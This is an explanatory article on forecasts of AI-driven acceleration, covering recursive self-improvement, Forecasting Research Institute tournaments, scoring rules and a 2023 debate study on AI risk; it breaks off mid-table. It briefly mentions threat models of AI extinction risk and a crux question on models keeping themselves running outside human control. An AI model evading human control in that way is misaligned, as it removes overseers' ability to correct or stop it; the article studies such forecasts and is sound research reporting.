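# Superforecaster and expert panel forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

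## What these forecasts measure and how to read them

AI-driven acceleration is a speed-up in AI progress, science or economic growth that comes from AI doing the work, especially AI research. Since 2022, researchers have run tournaments, panels and surveys that ask people for numerical forecasts of it. The participants are mostly AI specialists, economists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, mainly world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute runs most of the larger studies. Superforecasters have mostly expected slower change than the AI specialists. Both groups' forecasts are easy to misread, partly because "AI progress" covers several things that can change at different rates.

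### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the step Good left implicit, which is that the process can repeat, with one system building a second and the second building a third. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

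Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, divide the feedback loop in AI research into two halves. In the first, AI systems add to the research workforce. In the second, that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The first half is already visible in figures they cite from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI's share of approved code there rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving no more than broad oversight, and by August it did 26%.

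It is much less clear whether the second half then keeps accelerating. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, and some tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can also take three months or more, no matter how capable its planners are.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this tug-of-war into a condition. They work with elasticities, that is, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or computing power, if

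(effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

In agriculture and semiconductors the first term is well below 1, so steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. If it is 0.4 for AI, the loop through AI capability has to contribute more than 0.6 to keep the growth rate from falling. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that one extra point on a general index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%, and rising. These estimates suggest that AI was speeding up research in September 2026, but not yet by enough to sustain an acceleration on its own.

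AI research automation (AI taking over the tasks that improve AI) and an intelligence explosion are different events, and a forecaster can think the first nearly certain and the second unlikely. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean years of advances squeezed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A probability of an explosion is of little use unless the reader knows which meaning the forecaster had in mind.

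### Capability, research speed, adoption, growth and harm

The most direct questions are about capability, such as what score the best system will reach on a given test by a given date. Questions about the speed of AI research are harder to write because the evidence is inside companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey round designed around the feedback loop, including questions on scores on a hard programming test, hiring of junior staff at technology firms, company value per employee and the capacity of large data centres. These are indirect signs, since companies could, for example, stop hiring junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

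In the institute's scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, a capability counts once some system can do the task reliably for no more than a human professional would cost. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, told respondents to consider only capabilities and ignore adoption, since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep a capable system out of use. A high probability for the rapid scenario is therefore not a forecast of how many firms will use such systems.

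In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, compares AI to a battery because its capabilities build up quickly but reach the world more slowly. This distinction seems to help explain why economists disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

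Economic growth could also lag for a technical reason. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI itself, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop of AI improving AI could advance the narrow capabilities quickly while the broad ones fall behind. Harm depends on other factors too, such as whether safeguards arrive before dangerous capabilities do. A forecaster could therefore expect highly capable AI but little harm by 2030, or severe harm from modest systems used by malicious people.

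### Superforecasters and where their record comes from

The label goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, and began collecting checkable predictions from experts. The results he published in 2005 showed that the specialists did barely better than chance.

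From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a larger test, a tournament in which university teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of online volunteers. Each year it picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them together in teams. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of them kept the status from one year to the next, far too many for luck to explain. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. The company Good Judgment Inc. now also gives superforecaster status to top performers from its public forecasting site.

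This strong record comes from a tournament that mostly asked about events between a month and a year away, and its organisers chose questions to which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Studies of AI often cover 2040 or 2100, and sometimes include events that many participants consider far less than 1% likely. Kokotajlo thinks geopolitics is somewhat predictable up to two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty. The forecasting habit most clearly associated with accuracy was starting from how often comparable events had happened, but nobody has settled what AI research automation is comparable to.

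Evidence on long-range forecasts is thin and also comes from politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic, so the results could support trusting either AI specialists or generalists on AI. Kokotajlo thinks the superforecasters' practices look like general truth-finding skills, since people who did well on some subjects tended to do well on others. That is a reason to listen to them on AI, but a weaker one than a track record on AI would be.

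### The Forecasting Research Institute

Tetlock's group, the Forecasting Research Institute, then turned to these harder cases. When it announced its founding, soon after running its first big tournament in 2022, it listed low-probability events and long-run outcomes among the gaps it meant to fill. Its core team was Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs.

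Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million over three years, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists a further $10.08 million. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a separate $1.07 million grant for the panel of AI experts. That grant came from the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI, so the funder has its own views on the subject. Craig Falls, a private donor, also supported the panel.

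### Kinds of forecast

A *probability forecast* gives the chance that an event will happen. Its meaning depends on the resolution rule, the test fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. For example, Mayland forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 forecast is low because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. A proof published in December 2026 could not count before December 2028.

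Some questions have no outside measurement, and the panelists' later answers settle them. A forecast on such a question is partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

For quantities, forecasters in these studies usually give a *quantile forecast*, the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of not exceeding. Reports then give the median forecaster's answer, which is the middle one when ranked from lowest to highest. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 60%, the median is 5% and the average is almost 20%. Neither number describes a consensus, and "the median expert" may be a different person on every question.

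Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, which measures how much the experts disagreed. The median expert's own lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%, which measures how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges are nearly the same here, but they could easily have differed. Confident experts who contradict one another would give widely spread central forecasts, each with a narrow range of its own.

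A *conditional forecast* assumes that something else has happened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes both an unconditional median forecast of 2.5% annual US growth and forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress. Suppose two economists both expect growth to average 6% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the other 5%. Their overall expectations are 2.8% and 2.2%, even though they agree about how AI would affect growth. Quoting only the 6% would leave out that both think rapid progress is unlikely. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because there is no outcome to compare them with if the condition is never met.

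### Scoring, and why honesty pays

The standard score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. (An older version doubles these values, and Kokotajlo's article uses it.)

Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 25%, and it happens. The first scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the second scores (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56, which is lower and therefore better. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.06. A single event is little evidence of who is the better forecaster. If both people give the same forecasts for ten such events and only one happens, the first averages 0.09 and the second 0.11. If two happen, the second does slightly better.

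The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules, which, as Witkowski (2021) notes, meteorologists developed in the 1950s to reward truthful forecasts as well as to compare forecasters. The proof of honesty is short. Let *q* be what someone really believes and *p* what they report. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last part does not depend on the reported probability. The first part is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than one's true belief makes the expected score worse. A person who believes 25% but reports 10%, perhaps to seem level-headed, has an expected score of 0.21 instead of 0.1875.

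Quantile forecasts have their own proper scoring rule, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 25% quantile, it penalizes an overestimate three times as heavily per unit as an underestimate, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling at or below.

Harford reports scores from ForecastBench, the institute's running comparison of human and AI forecasters, which show that superforecasters are more accurate than ordinary people but far from perfect. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The equivalent Brier scores, where lower is better, are roughly 0.10 for the superforecaster, 0.14 for the ordinary person and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

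The guarantee that scoring rewards honest forecasts has limits that matter for AI. Murphy and colleagues point out that large prizes for the top few can encourage extreme forecasts, because a forecaster who gambles is more likely to come first than a careful one. Squared error also hardly separates small probabilities. If an event does not happen, the scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by only about 0.0001. A score that arrives in 2040 is also a weak incentive in 2025, and forecasters who correctly predicted human extinction would not be alive to be rewarded.

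### The main studies

The institute did not run all of the main studies; Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most studies questioned their participants once, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first question LEAP repeated. The dates below are fieldwork dates unless marked otherwise, and the participant counts for the growth study come from a Forecasting Research Institute summary (2026).

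| When | Study | Participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | 169 superforecasters and experts | How likely are global catastrophe and human extinction, from AI and other causes? |
| 2023 | Debate study on AI risk | AI skeptics and worried experts | Why do the two camps disagree, and does discussion move them? |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Thousands of AI researchers | When will AI reach given milestones, and with what effects? |
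| July 2025 (published) | Biosecurity study | Biosecurity experts and superforecasters | How much do language models add to biological risk? |
| June 2025 onward | LEAP | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public in the first three rounds | How fast will AI advance and spread? |
| November–December 2025 | LEAP, Wave 4 | The same panel | Will AI speed up AI research? |
| October 2025–February 2026 | Growth study | 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters, 401 members of the public | What will AI do to the US economy? |
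| 2026 | LEAP, Wave 8 | The same panel | When will general AI arrive, and how large will AI's impact be by 2040? |

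## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The XPT was the first of these studies, and most of its headline questions concerned the chance that nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or AI would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. It also covered AI progress, because the danger from AI depends partly on how capable it becomes before then. The organisers also wanted to find out whether specialists and superforecasters whose initial forecasts were far apart would come to agree if they had months to argue and could earn money by arguing well.

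### Who took part and what they did

The institute's 2025 count was 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 169 people in all. Rose Hadshar, who wrote a series of posts about the results with the institute in 2023, gave the figures as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This looks like a mistake, because Hadshar's own table of AI risk forecasts includes 88 superforecasters.

Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The organisers wrote to laboratories, think tanks and university departments, advertised through their own networks and chose from about 500 applicants. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, calls the result a convenience sample in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts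 were younger than might be expected, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risk as one of its main priorities. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

It is hard to tell which way this selection shifted the forecasts. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger.

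*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by economist Matt Clancy, uses the tournament's forecasts and counts 59 questions. Every participant had to answer the questions about the main risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI spending. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

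Participants first gave forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and all participants together wrote more than five million words of explanation.

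### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For questions that would resolve early, the organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule to decide who would get them. To reward persuasion, they also paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most helpful by their teammates.

Neither method works for a forecast about 2100. Short-run events that could stand in for the distant ones are also hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* a few months before the tournament. The XPT therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a personal forecast, then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts without seeing either group's answers. Predictions closer to those answers scored higher.

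The idea is that if the people in the target group are careful and weigh the same evidence, the best guess at their conclusion is whatever the evidence seems to support. That is also the forecaster's own honest view, so guessing well takes the same work as forecasting well. This reasoning fails when the forecaster thinks the target group is biased. Someone who puts the risk at 5% but expects superforecasters to say 0.5% does best by predicting 0.5%. The choice of group also matters. Karger gives the example of a random New Yorker, for whom the best prediction on a hard question might be 50%.

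Karger and co-workers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. A third of them had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to try harder on short-run questions, but it doesn't show how well the method works for events 80 years away.

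The published long-run numbers are mostly the personal forecasts, for which nobody was paid. Karger says the report concentrates on these unincentivised forecasts, although Hadshar describes the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivised. The rewards could therefore have influenced the best-known figures only indirectly, by getting people to think about the subject.

Participants who scored well at reciprocal prediction tended to give lower risks. Hadshar compares each group with its top fifth on this measure. The forecast chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 falls from 0.38% to 0.088% among superforecasters and from 3% to 0.24% among AI experts. This may not mean that people with better judgement saw less danger, because only five AI experts were in the top fifth. The superforecasters also owed their higher scores to predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts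 at predicting experts. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known their friends' opinions.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The overall medians come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for single causes come from Hadshar and from Karger's interview. In the figures for single causes, "experts" means specialists in that cause where the tournament had them.

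| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed on the asteroid risk in the last row, which suggests that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The frequency of asteroid impacts can be estimated from a long record, and the groups disagreed about risks that have no such record.

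Other evidence suggests that such small percentages depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public the same questions, their median answer for extinction from AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. It then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, and their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger shortened the list and found that some of them were just picking its lowest number. People who think about probabilities for a living should be less easily swayed, but by 2024 the institute had not run the same test on experts or superforecasters.

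Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only some of the gap between the two groups on AI. In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The respondents were slightly different people from those in the table.

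### Advanced AI and very fast growth

The main capability question was when a single system would pass four tests. It had to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another question was when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

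Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports these medians. The last three rows come from the later survey, which more people answered.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which a system passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
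| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| Later survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Later survey: growth above 15% by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
| Later survey: growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Growth above 15% is the closest of these to AI-driven acceleration in the economy. It requires world output in some year to exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. Karger regards the disagreement over this question as one of the strongest in the tournament outside the risk questions, and thinks it helps explain the gap on risk. Both groups expected impressive systems within a few decades, but the superforecasters thought the world would absorb them gradually and under regulation, while many experts thought growth might explode.

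The 25% for AI experts deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it comes from five people. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the later survey, the median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The survey offered no rewards or discussion, so its answers may be more careless, but a median of five answers can change a lot when one person changes their mind. The other AI questions also had small samples, with nine AI experts giving dates for the four tests and five answering the question about Bostrom.

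The survey answers also contradict each other. Growth above 15% must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070, since the later deadline includes the earlier one. All three groups nevertheless gave a higher median for 2070, and the AI experts' median was three times as high. This is probably because the 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", while the 2100 question only described the growth rate. If a label can triple an answer, small differences between groups on such questions mean little. The superforecasters' medians differed far less, at 3% for 2100 and 3.75% for 2070, and were well below those of the experts as a whole on every version of the question.

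### Spending, computing power and algorithms

A few of the tournament's questions were about the inputs to AI progress. In May 2023 Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released a model called the Direct Approach that offers a way to see what those forecasts would imply. The model extends *scaling laws*, the regular improvement in AI models as developers train them with more computing power, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system. It then projects when developers could afford a training run that large.

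*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar 2023) replaced Epoch's figures for algorithms and spending with the tournament's and left everything else unchanged. "Experts" here means all the tournament's experts, because only five to seven AI specialists answered.

| | Epoch's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs* | | | |
| Algorithmic progress (powers of ten a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
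| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34%–91.4% | 6.4%–11% | 5.7%–19.5% |
| *Outputs* | | | |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Epoch assumed that better algorithms would make training 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient each year, while the superforecasters' range is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 times. Growth in spending affects the result most. Hadshar calculates in a companion post, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, that the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling of spending only every 8.4 years. At that pace, the world's most expensive training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million.

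The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters. Epoch's range for spending extends a trend from 2009 to 2022, while the forecasters' figure is an average over the 26 years to 2050. Growth of 34% a year for 26 years would multiply spending about 2,000 times, so they had reason to expect some slowing. On algorithms, the forecasts covered only the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which may not improve at the same rate as that of language models.

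The teams explained their low forecasts in writing. Some forecasters thought spending on the largest training runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. They pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google and a shortage of training text, and some suspected that researchers had been spending to show off. Algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet had improved 44-fold in seven years, but one team noted that such rates are hard to sustain and tend to fall. Those who expected more spending cited rivalry between rich companies or a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. At least one forecaster took the feedback loop seriously and gave astronomical figures for the largest project, because an AI-driven economic explosion could pay for almost anything.

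The superforecasters' prediction of training costs may already have been too low when they made it. They settled on $35 million for the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the forecast. The superforecasters could not have known this because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. Still, a forecast for 2024 should have allowed for undisclosed projects.

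The dates at the bottom of the table are the model's outputs and differ from the participants' own forecasts. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070, but their own median was 3.75%. Hadshar concludes that they would probably reject the model's assumptions. That is probably right, but the two numbers also describe different events. The 53% is for AI that performs an economically transformative task as well as a person, and the 3.75% is for growth above 15%. The superforecasters' 13% forecast for AGI by 2070 describes an event closer to the model's, but it is still far below 53%.

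Hadshar did the same exercise with an older model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimates the computing power needed by comparison with biological quantities. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date was about 2090, compared with Cotra's own medians of 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. Most of the difference again came from slower growth in spending, along with a slower fall in the price of computing power, which the superforecasters expected to halve every 4.1 years against Cotra's 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though the questions were again not quite the same. Their long timelines in these models came mostly from doubting that companies would keep paying for much larger training runs.

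### What four months of argument changed

Forecasts moved most clearly on extinction from AI by 2100. Between the first stage and the last, the median AI expert went from 6% to 3% and the median superforecaster from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio between the two medians fell from 12 to about 8. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this change. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if each forecast counts as independent, which is doubtful among people who had been talking for months. News about AI safety over the summer could also have reassured the experts.

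On the 45 shorter-run questions, including those on spending and algorithms, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the organisers to measure how the groups moved relative to each other. The spread of estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts. On Bostrom affirming AGI, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the AI experts' grew by 207%. There were five to nine AI experts, so one person could account for much of that growth. The superforecasters seem to have settled on a common view of their own.

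Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically updating on evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome will come too late to embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how much AI risk others would forecast. Both findings fit this explanation, but they would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come late and that the reasons to expect it are obvious. The abstract reports no similar test of the least worried participants.

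Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found hardly any difference in what they expected over the next few years. Nobody could identify a coming event that one group expected and the other did not. In 2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

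Critics, including some participants, blame the tournament itself. Several participants thought others had made little effort or were closed-minded. By the time superforecasters and experts met in the third stage, they had been participating for months. They didn't have to post, and they communicated only through written comments. Karger remembers exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further. Karger thought some discussions were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

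Dropout made this worse. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters had fewer and fewer experts to argue with. Karger accepts that this was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but is less worried about the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either. The claim about those who left is a guess that nobody can check.

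The tournament's timing was also unlucky, because forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most people had used a capable chatbot. The later survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, hints at how much that mattered. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. This shows no clear effect of ChatGPT on their economic forecasts that winter, although some of them may have replied before trying it.

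Karger responds to the complaint about effort that it could be made about any study of busy people, and that this one got more from its participants than earlier studies of the same risks. That is fair, but it does not show that better discussion would have failed. Karger would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more, and also suspects that the groups may agree more about what to do than about the probabilities. The surveys offer some support for this, since both groups gave AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. In the spring of 2023, the institute tested the complaint about effort with 22 people and AI as the only subject.

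## The 2023 study that paired AI skeptics with worried experts

One explanation for the stalemate in the 2022 tournament was that the two sides had barely engaged with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by having 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI debate it for eight weeks. They also asked the participants to find the events that could happen by 2030 and would most change their minds.

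### Eight weeks of debate

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers started their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Several of them also had good public forecasting records, so the study did not simply compare forecasting skill with expertise.

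The debate ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The skeptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls and paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

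The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

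At the end of the study, the most worried skeptic's forecast was still lower than the least worried expert's. Six experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave regulation or growing public attention to AI risk as their reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The experts knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and require many things to go wrong. The skeptics knew that the experts thought nobody could yet reliably control what an advanced AI would want, and that developers had reasons to hurry. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one place and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still felt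 misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without having thought hard about whether it is true. Still, the study makes it much harder to blame the 2022 result on lack of effort.

Such debates often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with people they disagreed with. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

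### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

For each question, participants gave the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that the crux event would happen, and the chance of a catastrophe if it did. The chance of a catastrophe if the event did *not* happen follows from these, because a forecaster's present belief must equal the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances:

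present belief = (chance of yes × belief after yes) + (chance of no × belief after no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show certain dangerous behaviour by 2030, and would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if it did. That possibility contributes 0.35 × 28 = 9.8 percentage points of her current 20%, so the possibility that AI does not show the behaviour must contribute the other 10.2. Her forecast if it does not is therefore 10.2 / 0.65 = 15.7%.

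A forecaster who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. One skeptic noticed this during the study. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they immediately raised it tenfold.

A crux is worth more when the two later beliefs are far apart and both answers are likely. The simplest way to measure this is the average squared change in belief, which works out as

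chance of yes × chance of no × (belief after yes − belief after no)²

For Alice this is 0.35 × 0.65 × (0.28 − 0.157)², or about 0.0034. If she gave the event only a 1% chance, the same difference in beliefs would produce a value less than a twentieth as large. A crux has no value if the answer wouldn't change the person's forecast. For example, the data in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include a skeptic who gave a 15% chance to a set of serious cyberattacks, many of them using AI, and a 3% chance to catastrophe whether or not they happened.

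The study used a logarithmic version, which gives changes between very small probabilities more weight than squaring does. It then compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe was coming. Alice's crux has 2.08% of the perfect question's value, which was typical of the better questions for the worried experts. The median for each participant's own best question was 5.3% among the experts and 9.5% among the skeptics.

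The skeptics' low starting point limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median skeptic's forecast would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but the median skeptic gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance, which made them a poor crux even though they would be a strong warning sign.

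### Why the best crux would close only about 5% of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every worried expert, 121 pairs in all, to find questions that might bring the sides together. The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could keep themselves running outside human control. This was the best crux for 49 pairs, counting its quick and hour-long versions together. The next best question came first for only seven.

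The report shows the calculation for the median pair on this question, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a worried expert with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
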